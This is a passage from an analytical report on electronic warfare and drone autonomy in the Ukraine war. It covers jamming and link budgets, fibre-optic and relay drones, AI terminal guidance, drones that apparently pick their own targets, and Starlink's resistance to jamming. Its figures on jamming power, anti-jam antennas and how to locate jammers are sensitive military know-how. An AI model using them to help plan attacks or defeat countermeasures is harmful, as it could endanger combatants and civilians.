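Drone teams also interfered with one another's signals. Jajcay reports that in the busiest parts of the front, up to a dozen teams could be competing for a handful of frequencies, partly because their cheap radios offered few. A team sometimes waited half an hour for a free frequency. If two drones ended up on the same channel, the interference usually caused a crash. Russian drones used the same frequencies.

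Frequency hopping makes the change automatic. The transmitter and receiver switch channels many times a second, following a sequence that both calculate from a shared secret key. An enemy without the key must either jam all the channels at once or detect each new channel and jam it before the next switch. A jammer that spreads its power evenly over 100 channels puts 1% of it (20 dB less) into each, which cuts its reach in the example from 22 km to 2.2 km.

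Frequency hopping protects commands better than video. An analogue video channel is roughly 20 MHz wide, so 100 separate channels would take up 2 GHz, far more than a cheap radio and antenna can cover. Digital compression reduces the problem but requires better electronics. In Jajcay's experience, digital links and frequency hopping were only starting to appear on FPV drones, and most still used simple, unencrypted analogue radios.

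### Relay drones

A relay is a second drone that hovers between the pilot and the attack drone and retransmits signals in both directions. It helps most when terrain blocks the signal. Over smooth ground, an antenna on a 2-metre mast has line of sight to a drone one metre above the ground out to about 10 km, while a relay at 100 metres has it out to about 45 km. Drones often lose contact just before impact, when they drop behind trees or buildings. Jajcay's colleagues sometimes dealt with this by making the drone climb, pointing it at the target and letting momentum carry it the rest of the way, which made it hard to hit anything as small as a doorway.

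A relay is less effective against a strong jammer. In the earlier example, the drone is 10 km from its operator and 2 km from a 50-watt jammer at the target, and the jamming is 31 dB stronger than the command. With a 1-watt relay directly on the drone's path, 8 km from the operator, the drone receives its commands from 2 km away, and the difference falls to 17 dB. But the relay also has to receive the commands, and because it is only 4 km from the jammer, the jamming there is 23 dB stronger than the command. Both figures are still above the 10 dB that the example receiver tolerates.

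A directional antenna can make up the difference at the relay, since a hovering drone can keep one pointed at its operator far more easily than a diving attack drone can. But the height that makes the relay useful also exposes it to jamming. Its receiver at 100 metres is probably above the jammer's horizon, while a pilot's video receiver near the ground may be below it. The team must also fly and recharge a second aircraft and find more free frequencies. If the enemy shoots down the relay, every drone that depends on it loses contact.

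### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone doesn't use radio. It carries a spool of thin glass fibre that unwinds as it flies, so it lays the cable behind it instead of dragging it along the ground. A converter at each end turns electrical signals into light and back. Commands travel one way and video the other, and because both stay inside the glass, radio jammers can't affect them and hills and buildings don't block them.

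The Kyiv Independent notes that Russia introduced fibre-optic drones first. Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. According to the Atlantic Council, fibre-optic drones attacked the roads that supplied those troops and contributed to Ukraine losing 25% more vehicles there than Russia.

The fibre is the hard part of a fibre-optic drone to make. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), the head of the manufacturer TAF Industries says the drone is simpler than a radio one in most other respects because it has no radio modules or antennas. The glass has no thick protective sheath, and a kink or uneven winding can ruin a spool. Russia orders wound spools from China. Ukrainian firms had to learn to wind their own, mostly on homemade machines, and a momentary power cut could spoil a batch.

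The spool of fibre-optic cable weighs more than a kilogram, while a typical FPV drone carries at most 1.5 kg of explosive, so longer range means a smaller warhead or battery. Most units fly fibre-optic drones to 15–25 km, though some models reach 40 or 50 km. The pilot has to avoid snagging the cable and can't easily circle a target or double back. Jajcay never used fibre-optic drones himself, but several pilots he spoke to actively resisted them. Used cable also glints in the sun and can lead an enemy back to the launch site.

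Reliability has been uneven. bne IntelliNews' *Russia pulling ahead of Ukraine in optical fibre drone arms race edge* quotes a success rate of only 30% for Ukrainian fibre-optic drones because the cable kept breaking. At the time of Jajcay's article in June 2025, a drone with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a comparable radio drone. Radio flights cost about $500 and hit 43% of the time, so a $1,000 fibre-optic drone would have needed to hit 86% of the time to match their cost per hit. The extra expense made sense mainly where jamming stopped radio drones from working at all.

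Both armies bought fiber-optic drones in large numbers anyway. Ukraine's military received 374,000 through central contracts in 2025, according to defence ministry figures in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total* (2026). By April 2026 it had received another 92% or more of that total, so average monthly deliveries had risen from about 31,000 to at least 86,000.

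The Institute for the Study of War puts Ukraine's total FPV production in 2025 at close to three million. The centrally bought fibre-optic drones were about an eighth of that, although this leaves out those that volunteers and individual units bought. That fits an official's statement to Ukrainska Pravda in January 2026 that fibre-optic drones made up at most 15% of all drones along the front. The 70% that Vivdych reported for the National Guard in September 2026 was up from about a fifth, but the figure for the whole front may be lower because the Guard is only one part of the forces.

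The Russian numbers are less certain. Alexey Chadayev, who runs the drone maker Ushkuynik, said in September 2025 that Russia was producing more than 50,000 fibre-optic drones a month, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia doubles fiber-optic drone production in 2025, ISW says* (2025). That would be about 30% of Russia's average monthly FPV output for the year. But bne IntelliNews attributes 40,000 to 60,000 a month to Ushkuynik alone, and the company has an obvious interest in a high number. Soldiers' accounts also differ. One Ukrainian pilot told Ukrainska Pravda that the Russians had almost completely switched to fibre, but in October 2025 the Institute for the Study of War cited a brigade near Kharkiv that still faced mostly radio drones, which the brigade attributed to a shortage of trained Russian operators.

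A cable lets a pilot keep flying a drone live under heavy jamming, but someone has to bring the drone and its ground station to within a few tens of kilometres of the target. An AI system in a distant data centre could in principle fly the drone through that station, but it would need a second link to the station, and people or machines at the front to launch each drone.

Ukrainian drone crews used to carry three to five different control systems. The defence ministry has introduced a universal ground station to replace them. This makes the crews' work easier, but it would also let whoever controls the station's software affect many manufacturers' drones at once.

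### What jamming costs the jammer

A jammer disrupts every receiver within range that uses the frequencies it jams, including those on its own side. In 2023 Watling and Reynolds found that Russian crews made little effort to coordinate their jamming with other activities and were free to use it aggressively whenever deployed. Ukrainian crews usually warned Jajcay's team before jamming, but the team then could not fly, sometimes for several hours. Infantry with portable jammers often switched them on as soon as they heard a drone, without checking whose it was.

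The Russians had the same problem. When they jammed Jajcay's frequencies, their own drones could not fly either. An army can try to jam one band and fly in another, but this is hard when both sides buy similar cheap radios. Fibre-optic drones are controlled by cable, so an army that mostly flies them can jam the radio bands with much less harm to itself.

Jamming also reveals where the jammer is. In free space, a receiver that can just detect an operator's 1-watt transmitter at 5 km can detect a 50-watt jammer at about 35 km. Receivers in two places can each measure the direction of the signal, and the jammer is where the two lines cross. Ukrainian forces have used drones to attack known jammers before firing satellite-guided rockets from HIMARS launchers, and the Washington Post reports that this worked in some cases. Russia's Shipovnik-Aero jammer is harder to find because it gives off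 a weak signature and can imitate other transmitters.

Jammer crews therefore have good reasons to transmit briefly, move often or stay silent until a drone approaches. They must also divide limited power between frequencies, some of which their own army needs. Nobody can jam everywhere all the time. This helps mission orders more than live piloting, because an order can wait for a gap in the jamming.

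### A forecast that missed the cable

*Drone Wars Endgame* imagines an army of fully autonomous drones that exchange messages by narrow laser beams. It argues that jamming would largely fail against them because they would need few messages, a more powerful laser could not drown out a sufficiently directional one, and jammers, which have to transmit, would be easy targets.

In an update on 9 December 2025, the writer still thought that jamming shouldn't work, but had not expected "so many fibre drones" and said that predicting fields full of used cable "would have sounded crazy". The forecast was right that jamming could be beaten, but for FPV drones the first solution to spread kept the human pilot. It was also partly right about jammers, which became targets, though this did not stop jamming.

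Laser links through open air are hard to use on a small drone. A beam that spreads by one part in a thousand is only 10 metres wide after 10 km, so both ends have to aim precisely while the drone shakes and turns. Fog, smoke or a line of trees can block the beam. A fibre-optic cable also carries laser light, but it needs no aiming and can follow the drone behind a building.

The update's objection to autonomy is that an expensive onboard processor is hard to justify when a human could do the job. This is reasonable for a single-use drone. The FPV drones in Jajcay's team had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation, so the pilot navigated using knowledge of the terrain and a navigator's spoken directions. A drone that did this alone would need extra sensors, a computer, and software able to recognize a half-hidden vehicle in bad light. Each attack would destroy that hardware,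 while a pilot with about five weeks of basic training and some practice could go on to fly the next drone.

Cable also let armies keep using pilots they had already trained, without waiting for reliable target recognition or testing it against every kind of camouflage. In 2024 and early 2025 this probably mattered more than the price of the parts, because cable was still expensive.

The price comparison has since shifted back and forth. According to a Financial Times report relayed by the Russian state outlet Vesti in November 2026, fibre rose from about $4 per kilometre in the spring to $30. The Ukrainian news agency UNN relays almost the same figure. At $4, the bare fibre for a 20 km flight costs $80, so an onboard computer could hardly be cheaper. At $30, the fibre costs $600, which is more than the full cost of one of Jajcay's radio flights.

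Guidance software had meanwhile improved, and *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Trench Art, 2026) reported in July that AI-guided attack drones had become common on the Ukrainian side. They had not replaced cable, as the National Guard's 70% figure in September shows. But cable is getting harder for Ukraine to buy. Russia has secured about 60 million km of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations*, and AI data centre builders are competing for the same fibre.

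## 2023 to 2026: guidance and navigation move onto the drone

A cable protects the link between pilot and drone. Terminal guidance and visual navigation, which Ukrainian and Russian developers have worked on since at least 2023, make the drone less dependent on radio. Most small attack drones still need a pilot until shortly before impact, but some longer-range ones now navigate without a pilot, and a few probably pick their own targets.

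### How a drone finishes an attack alone

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv of an FPV drone from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes terminal guidance modules. A pilot flew the drone by hand and picked a target, an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash on the monitor showed that the software had locked on to the car's image, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. On this model of drone, the onboard computer takes over for about the last 500 metres.

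In combat the pilot may lose contact at this point. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian drone. The signal drops out several times on the way. A message then shows that the drone is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. After the lock, the message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking".

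The pilot decides where to search, what to attack and when, and after the lock the software only steers. But if the link has failed by then, nobody can call off the attack, even if the pilot realizes that the van on the screen is an ambulance.

The simplest software stores a patch of the picture and looks for the same patch in each new frame. If the patch has moved to the left, the drone turns left. Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* compares this to the autofocus on a camera. This software tends to fail when the target drives into shadow or behind a tree, because the patch no longer looks the same. Newer modules use a neural network, trained on combat footage, that recognizes the vehicle itself and can find it again.

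Following a moving target matters even over a short distance. A drone flying at 25 metres per second takes 20 seconds to cover 500 metres, and in that time a car at 40 km/h moves about 220 metres.

Object recognition also gives the software a small part in choosing the target. In the Reuters report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, Hunder (2025) quotes a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign "Mex", whose system had been trained to recognise cars and motorcycles. He says he can place his marker from two or three kilometres away and the software adjusts it to the car. If two cars were parked side by side, the software might determine which one the drone hit.

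### Early failures and the distance of the lock

*The war in Ukraine is spurring a revolution in drone warfare* (July 2023) described new Ukrainian software that had kept a drone on a preselected target despite Russian interference. Such software took about two more years to become common.

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes failures from this period. In footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In summer 2024, a Ukrainian manufacturer blamed slow progress on weak guidance algorithms. In May 2025, after almost two years of testing, another Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw". Its FPV drones' cameras could not recognize targets from 500 metres and the drones had trouble following moving ones, though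 guidance usually worked on fixed-wing drones. The institute concluded in June 2025 that neither army was using AI drones at scale and that both had turned to fibre-optic cable in the meantime.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from about the same time by the Washington think tank CSIS, is more optimistic. It reports that recognition distances had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat and 2 km in good conditions. These figures come largely from interviews with officers and manufacturers. The Fourth Law's 500-metre handover in late 2026 suggests that the more cautious manufacturer was closer to the truth for ordinary FPV drones.

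The lock-on distance matters because the pilot has to keep contact until the software locks onto the target. In the earlier example with a jammer beside the target, the better antenna keeps the link working until the drone is about 800 metres away. Software that locks on at 1 km can take over in time, but software that needs to be within 500 metres can't, unless the drone flies the 300 metres in between without a pilot or a locked target. With the ordinary antenna, the link fails more than 8 km from the target, so terminal guidance doesn't help.

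Pilots therefore still need good radios or a relay. One manufacturer in ISW's study said Russia exploited this in 2024 by placing jammers along the front line instead of near likely targets, so that drones lost contact soon after launch.

### Finding the way without satellites

Visual navigation guides the drone before it locks onto a target. Planners choose a route and load satellite pictures of the ground along it. In flight, the drone's inertial estimate of its position slowly drifts, as a cruise missile's does. Every so often, the computer compares the camera's view with the stored pictures, matches roads, rivers and other features, and corrects the estimate.

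If the estimate drifts by 2% of the distance flown, the drone would be 2 km off course after 100 km without a correction. Finding a match every 5 km would limit the drift to about 100 metres, plus any error in the match itself.

People choose the route, the pictures and the destination before take-off. The software works out only where the drone is and how to get back to the planned path. A drone can fly 200 km this way without choosing a target.

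American Tomahawk missiles already used this method in the 1980s, comparing camera images with stored pictures, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian autonomous weapons. The equivalent unit on Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kg. A computer the size of a credit card can now do the same job, so designers can put it on a cheap drone.

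Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that computer vision becomes unreliable where fighting has changed the terrain. Snow and fog can also hide the features the computer searches for.

A drone can also navigate without stored pictures by measuring how the ground shifts from one camera frame to the next. The American manufacturer Skydio uses this method on its X10D reconnaissance drone. According to CSIS, the method at first worked only below 30 metres, because too few distinct features were visible from higher up, but Skydio has since raised the limit to 300 metres. Small errors still add up over a long flight because the drone has no map to correct them.

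### When the software also picks the target

Ukraine's official position, as Hunder reported in November 2025, is that a human must make any decision to strike. This is hard to reconcile with what the defence ministry has since said about its "middle strike" drones, which attack roads, depots and command posts up to 200 km behind the front.

Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* relays the ministry's description, in which an operator flies the drone to a designated square on the map and the onboard system then takes over navigation and targeting. The system scans the ground, recognizes military equipment, puts a tracking marker on a target and dives. The description includes no step where the operator confirms the target. An operator with a working link might still be able to intervene, but the system is meant for places where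 the link often fails.

According to this account, people choose the area and the kind of target, and the software picks the individual vehicle. The Israeli Harpy picked individual radars in the same way in the 1980s. But the Harpy could recognize a radar by its signal, which few other things produce, while software that relies on a camera has to tell an army truck from a civilian one.

The military expert Oleksandr Kovalenko describes a similar division of work in InternetUA's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026). The operator brings the drone to the area, and if contact then fails, the drone searches for and identifies the target itself. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports a Swedish test in which a drone also selected what to bomb but relied on a map that a human had drawn. How much control this leaves people depends on the size of the area,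 since they have in effect chosen the target if the area contains one tank and nothing else, but very little if it contains 50 km of public road.

### What the hit rates show

The Fourth Law's TFL-1 guidance module costs about $70, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025). The company's claims about its effectiveness vary. Its chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said in September 2025 that the module made strikes two to four times as effective, according to Litnarovych's *Ukraine just put AI into its FPV drones and they're already winning*. DroneXL gives the figure as two to five times and says the module adds 10–20% to the cost of each drone. It also cites preliminary data from one brigade whose hit rate rose from 20% to 80%.

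A unit's hit rate can quadruple only if it starts at 25% or lower. A module that defeated all enemy jamming would have raised the hit rate of Jajcay's team from 43% to about 62%, a 1.4-fold increase. So if the larger claims are true, they describe units that had low hit rates because their pilots were new or the jamming was unusually heavy.

CSIS reports a similar jump in hit rate, from 10–20% to 70–80%, for drones with autonomous navigation. It also says units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These drone counts add little evidence because they follow almost directly from the hit rates. A unit uses about eight drones per hit at a 12% hit rate and 1.3 at 75%. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces accepted a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target, while Jajcay counted a strike as successful only if the drone hit the intended target and exploded.

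The closest thing to an independent measurement, from Ukraine's Nemesis brigade, is much less impressive. According to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*, the TFL-1 hit its target in all ten early trials. The brigade then bought 100 modules and reported about 50% success in the first 20 combat uses. With so few flights, the true rate could plausibly be between 30% and 70%. The perfect trial score conflicts with this only slightly, even ignoring the easier trial conditions, because a module that hits 80% of the time would score ten out of ten in about one series in nine.

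Even a 50% hit rate may be worth paying for. Adding a $100 module to one of Jajcay's $500 drones raises the cost by a fifth, so the hit rate has to rise from 43% to about 52% to keep the cost per hit the same. If jamming had cut a unit's hit rate to 20%, the module would have to raise it to 24% to pay for itself.

The reported hit rate also depends heavily on which flights are counted. Suppose jamming or a fault stops 30% of drones before the pilot finds a target, the other 70% lock on, and 90% of those hit. The manufacturer can truthfully report a 90% hit rate, although only 63% of the drones the brigade launched hit a target.

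Skilled pilots may still do better than the software. Euromaidan Press sums up a Forbes report as "Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate—yet human pilots remain superior". One likely reason is that a good pilot with a clear picture, unlike the guidance in the intercepted video, can aim for a particular weak point on a vehicle, which matters against armour.

The software probably helps the least skilled pilots most. CSIS found that soldiers could learn the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, compared with the five weeks of basic training that Jajcay describes. An army with these modules needs fewer experienced pilots, but it still needs someone near the front to launch each drone and fly it most of the way.

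The Fourth Law's TFL-1 guidance is now also used on several manufacturers' drones. The Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy began mass production of FPV drones with the TFL-1 in September 2025. In July 2026 the military approved a TAF Industries model that carries it, according to 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026). Stanislavova (2026), in *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge*, reports that The Fourth Law is merging with its sister company Odd Systems, which makes thermal cameras.

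### Ten thousand Hornets

The best evidence of large-scale use concerns a bigger drone, the Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone with a range of more than 200 km. It is made by the US company Perennial Autonomy, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded under another name. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), from the defence publisher Janes, reports that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets in Russia in three months, or about 110 a day. Most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting.

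Both statements come from one unnamed defence source, who gave no hit rate. But other evidence points to heavy use. Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026) describes Hornets hunting for supply trucks as far as 100 miles behind the front, in such numbers that they sometimes crossed paths.

Russian sources partly agree. According to Rozouvan, an unnamed security official told the state news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones striking Russia fly pre-programmed routes, but that operators still control some of those sent against high-value targets. If this is right, Ukraine keeps a live link for some of the strikes where a mistake would matter most.

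The Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin calls the Hornet's "smart AI" a myth in Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), saying the drone runs pre-set algorithms for navigation and recognition. Kuzyakin has an obvious reason to belittle an enemy weapon, but the description may well be accurate. Azhnyuk says much the same of The Fourth Law's products, calling them "just sort of calculators" and very different from the AI in data centres. The distinction doesn't matter for jamming, because a simple algorithm on board doesn't need a radio link either.

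### Russian drones that recognize targets

The Lancet, Russia's best-known attack drone, is a doubtful example of autonomy. One of its operators said in an interview that an AI function takes over in the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who examined footage of a Lancet attacking a naval drone thought its manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

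Terminal guidance has become common enough to appear on the much cheaper Molniya, a fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood. The operator locks on to a target, and if contact with the drone is lost, the software keeps guiding it toward the target. The software follows a moving shape that stands out from the background, without recognizing what the shape is. CSIS writes that all mass-produced versions have basic AI functions as standard. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets.

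A third drone, the V2U, is the strongest candidate for a weapon that chooses its own targets. Ukrainian specialists found an onboard computer that could recognize vehicles and people. Drones recovered in June and July 2025 also had a mobile network modem, but those recovered in October and November had no communication equipment. An operator could not have steered these later drones, and they had no control link to jam.

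Without a modem, the drone could have picked its own targets or flown to fixed coordinates. Its recognition software makes fixed coordinates less likely. Calibre Defence was more cautious about an earlier version, which also had satellite navigation, saying that an operator might pilot it or that it might navigate by satellite or on its own.

CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. This is weaker evidence than the missing modem because outsiders can only infer the plan. V2Us recovered in the following two months also still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the seven.

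Similar technology may since have reached the Molniya. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), a Molniya hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three people, and analysis of the debris showed that the drone had chosen the target itself. Debris can show that a drone was able to choose a target, but it is harder to tell from debris whether it did so on a particular flight. In TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*, the Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov describes a recovered drone with "only a camera and a computer", and says that Russia is using the V2U to train its neural network. Nearly all the published evidence on these drones comes from Ukrainian investigators, who have the wreckage but whose country is a party to the war.

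### Shaheds over Kyiv

Russia has tried both to replace the Shahed's satellite navigation and to protect it. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*, reported in September that Russian drones would soon carry anti-jam antennas with 20 elements. An antenna with $N$ elements can in principle cancel jamming from up to $N-1$ directions, or 19 in this case. Ukraine would need jammers in at least 20 well-separated directions to be sure of overwhelming it, or enough power to get through despite the cancellation. In practice the antenna would do somewhat worse, because jamming signals also reflect off buildings and hills and arrive from extra directions.

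Visual navigation avoids the problem. Molfar and AIN report that Russia fits a visual navigation module to the Molniya and to the Geran-4 and Geran-5, jet-powered successors to the Shahed. In 2025 a Ukrainian officer described a Shahed variant with an onboard Nvidia computer that could identify targets by itself. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field testing deadly next gen AI drone* reports Nvidia's reply that it does not sell these computers in Russia and would cut off any distributor that broke US export controls.

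Beskrestnov described Kyiv's two jamming zones after an attack on 2 December 2026 killed at least nine people and injured 49. According to UNITED24 Media, he wrote that because both zones worked, Russia was now shelling the city "practically 'at random'" with Shaheds that guide themselves.

If Beskrestnov is right, the jamming made the Shaheds less accurate but did not stop the attack. That makes it harder for Russia to destroy a particular power station, but people living nearby are still in danger. He gave no figures for how many Shaheds the jamming stopped or how far the others missed by, and as a presidential adviser on defence technology he has some interest in saying that the jamming works. "At random" might mean that the drones navigate poorly, or that they attack whatever they recognize.

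The jamming would also have stopped commanders from redirecting those Shaheds by radio once they were over the city. Commanders still chose when to launch them and where to send them.

### How far the shift has gone

In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, an article in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, Valle (2026) challenges talk of autonomous drone warfare by pointing out that in June 2026 people in Ukraine were still flying the drones by hand until close to the target. Full autonomy might be technically possible, but armies would be unlikely to want it.

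The first point is right for FPV drones. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. By November 2025 it had introduced dozens of guidance systems, some on thousands of drones each. If there were thirty systems, each on an average of 2,000 drones, that would be 60,000 drones, or 2% of the year's FPV production. The share has certainly grown since. But in September 2026, 70% of the National Guard's drones were fibre-optic, which a pilot flies all the way to the target. Radio drones with AI guidance therefore made up less than 30%, since some radio drones don't have it.

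Azhnyuk's forecasts were too optimistic. In July 2025 he hoped The Fourth Law's drones could work on their own by the end of the year. That September he expected most front-line drones to have terminal guidance within six to nine months, according to *The Fourth Law* from Ukraine's Arms Monitor. In October 2026 the company's test still began with a pilot selecting the target.

The objection is weaker for longer-range drones. Trench Art dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on middle-strike drones. It puts Ukraine's output of middle-strike drones at tens of thousands a year. At 10,000 in three months, the Hornet alone would account for a large part of that. The table gives rough estimates for late 2026 because neither army publishes a full count.

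| Type of drone | Who or what brings it to the area | Who or what picks the target | How far the shift has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian FPV drones | A pilot, by radio or cable | The pilot | Perhaps 5–25% have terminal guidance |
| Ukrainian middle-strike drones | An operator or a stored route, with visual navigation | Often software, within an area that people chose | Probably half or more of strikes use AI guidance |
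| Russian Molniya | An operator, with visual navigation on some | Usually the operator, with reports of software doing it in 2026 | Basic terminal guidance is standard |
| Russian V2U | Onboard navigation | Probably software | All recent examples, but a small fleet |
| Shahed and Geran drones | A stored route, though operators steer some by radio | Mostly planners before launch | Unknown, but enough fly autonomously to keep hitting Kyiv |
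| Large reconnaissance drones such as Russia's Orion | An operator | The operator | Very little |

ISW cites reports that Russia launched 30 to 50 V2U drones a day in mid-2025, or up to 1,500 a month. The V2U is the weapon that most clearly chooses its own targets, but its monthly launches equaled less than 1% of the roughly 170,000 FPV drones Russia was producing each month.

A jammer between the pilot and the target can therefore still stop most small radio-controlled drones, and an AI system trying to fly them from a data centre would face the same jamming. The most autonomous drones are fewer but reach much deeper. Ukraine produced close to three million FPV drones in 2025, or about 750,000 every three months, and 10,000 Hornets are little more than 1% of the quarterly figure. A typical FPV drone could not reach most of the Hornets' targets.

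Valle also argues, with good reason, that armies would hardly want full autonomy. Kovalenko warns that an error during a 200 km autonomous flight could lead a drone to attack friendly troops or civilians. That risk matters less to an army willing to accept such losses. Molfar and AIN argue that Russia is deliberately moving towards weapons that need no operator, because such weapons could attack moving targets deep behind the front without a satellite network like Starlink. They think even a 25% error rate would not matter much if the drones were cheap and numerous.

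The arithmetic only partly supports them. If Russia sends four such drones and each independently has a 25% chance of choosing wrongly, the chance that at least one attacks a proper target is 99.6%. But on average one of the four attacks something else, and the number of wrong attacks rises in proportion to the number of drones sent. The errors are also unlikely to be independent when every drone runs the same software. Russian crews already paint zebra stripes on their vehicles to confuse Ukrainian recognition software, and a pattern that fools one drone could fool every drone running the same model until somebody retrains the model.

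## 2022 to 2026: where central links kept working

Some long-distance links have survived years of war, even though drones' radio links failed so often that designers moved guidance onto the drones themselves. Starlink, a satellite internet network run by the American company SpaceX, carries commands and live video for Ukrainian forces along the whole front. Ukraine has also steered drones thousands of kilometres away over Russia's mobile phone networks. Both cases count against the view that electronic warfare forces armies to decentralize.

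### Why Starlink is hard to jam

A Starlink terminal is a flat antenna about half a metre across. It exchanges signals with a satellite roughly 550 km up, which passes the data, sometimes through other satellites, to a ground station connected to the internet. The pilot can sit anywhere with an internet connection.

The signals have frequencies between about 10.7 and 14.5 GHz, so their wavelengths are 2 to 3 cm. At these wavelengths a small antenna can form a beam 3 or 4 degrees wide and steer it electronically to follow the satellite. At 900 MHz, a frequency that many drones use for commands, a beam that narrow would need an antenna about 7 metres across.

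Suppose a jammer on the ground is 5.5 km from the terminal and radiates as strongly towards it as the satellite does. The satellite is 100 times farther away, so the jamming arrives 10,000 times as strong as the signal, a 40 dB difference. But the antenna points at the sky, and if it is 40 dB less sensitive towards the horizon than along its beam, the receiver picks up both equally strongly. Thomas Withington, the RUSI analyst, tells Pultarova and Kim (2026) in *Iran's Authorities Failed to Jam Starlink, a Lifeline for its People* that in practice the jammer's crew must know where the antenna is and get very close to it.

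An airborne jammer could enter the beam from above, but the beam keeps moving. According to Inside GNSS's *Can Russia’s Guarantor Jamming System Defeat the Starlink Mega-constellation?*, each satellite is overhead for only five to seven minutes, and terminals can switch between satellites as they move. Starlink had 11,154 satellites in orbit in October 2026, and in some regions more than 50 can be in view at once, according to *Fluid Antenna-Aided Robust Secure Uplink Transmission in LEO Satellite Constellations* (2026). Inside GNSS cites a Chinese estimate that blocking Starlink over an area the size of Taiwan would take at least 935 high-powered airborne jammers, about one per 40 square kilometres.

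An enemy can instead jam the satellite's receiver. The jammer and the user are then about equally far from the satellite, so a large dish on the ground can easily overpower a small terminal. The satellite's main protection is an antenna that suppresses signals from the jammer's direction. *Distributed Uplink Anti-Jamming in LEO Mega-Constellations via Game-Theoretic Beamforming* (2026) simulates a satellite 550 km above a user, with four jammers in a ring around that user. When the ring is wide, the satellite can suppress the jammers while losing very little of the user's signal. A tight ring is harder because the user and the jammers lie in almost the same direction; points 2.5 km apart on the ground are only a quarter of a degree apart as seen from the satellite.

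Starlink's reliance on GPS was also a weakness. A terminal needs to know its own position to work out which satellite to contact, and needs accurate time to synchronize with it. SpaceX has since written software that gets both from Starlink's own signals. Volodymyr Stepanets, who has advised the Ukrainian military on Starlink, told Pultarova and Kim that the software resists jamming well, though users have to install it first.

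### What jammers achieved in Ukraine and Iran

Sources disagree about Russian jamming of Starlink. According to *Russia and China are threatening SpaceX's Starlink satellite constellation, new report finds*, Ukrainian units began reporting outages in May 2024, which officials blamed on Russian tests of new equipment. Leaked American documents suggest that Russia had used at least three installations of a system called Tobol against Starlink in eastern Ukraine. Breaking Defense's *Counterspace capabilities advancing around the globe* (2025) cites a finding by the Secure World Foundation, which tracks weapons against satellites, that Russia was blocking Starlink with increasing success.

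Stepanets disagreed in January 2026, saying that nobody had shown even noticeable success against such a network. He estimated that a Russian jammer could affect an area about 10 km across. The disagreement is partly about scale, because a unit inside such an area may lose its link even though the area spans less than 1% of the length of a 1,200 km front.

Starlink kept working in Iran despite government jamming, though not equally well for every purpose. The government shut down the internet on 8 January 2026 during mass protests, and three days later it began jamming Starlink heavily in its cities. By then Iranians had about 50,000 smuggled terminals, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026). Filterwatch's *Starlink’s Resilience Despite Interference While Iran Moves Toward a Sustainable Isolation* (2026) reports that terminals in parts of Tehran lost 10–40% of their data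 packets, while few reports of jamming came from other cities. Losses reached 80% in some places at times.

A short order fits in one packet, which the sender can repeat until it arrives. One frame of video at 5 million bits per second and 25 frames per second fills about 17 packets. The table assumes packet losses are independent and the video has no error correction.

| Packets lost | Video frames that arrive complete | Average number of times a short order has to be sent |
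|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 6 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 1 in 6,000 | 1.7 |
| 80% | practically none | 5 |

Real video software can repair or hide some of the damage, so the table overstates the damage to video at the lower loss rates. Even so, jamming that makes a drone impossible to fly by hand may delay an order by only a few seconds.

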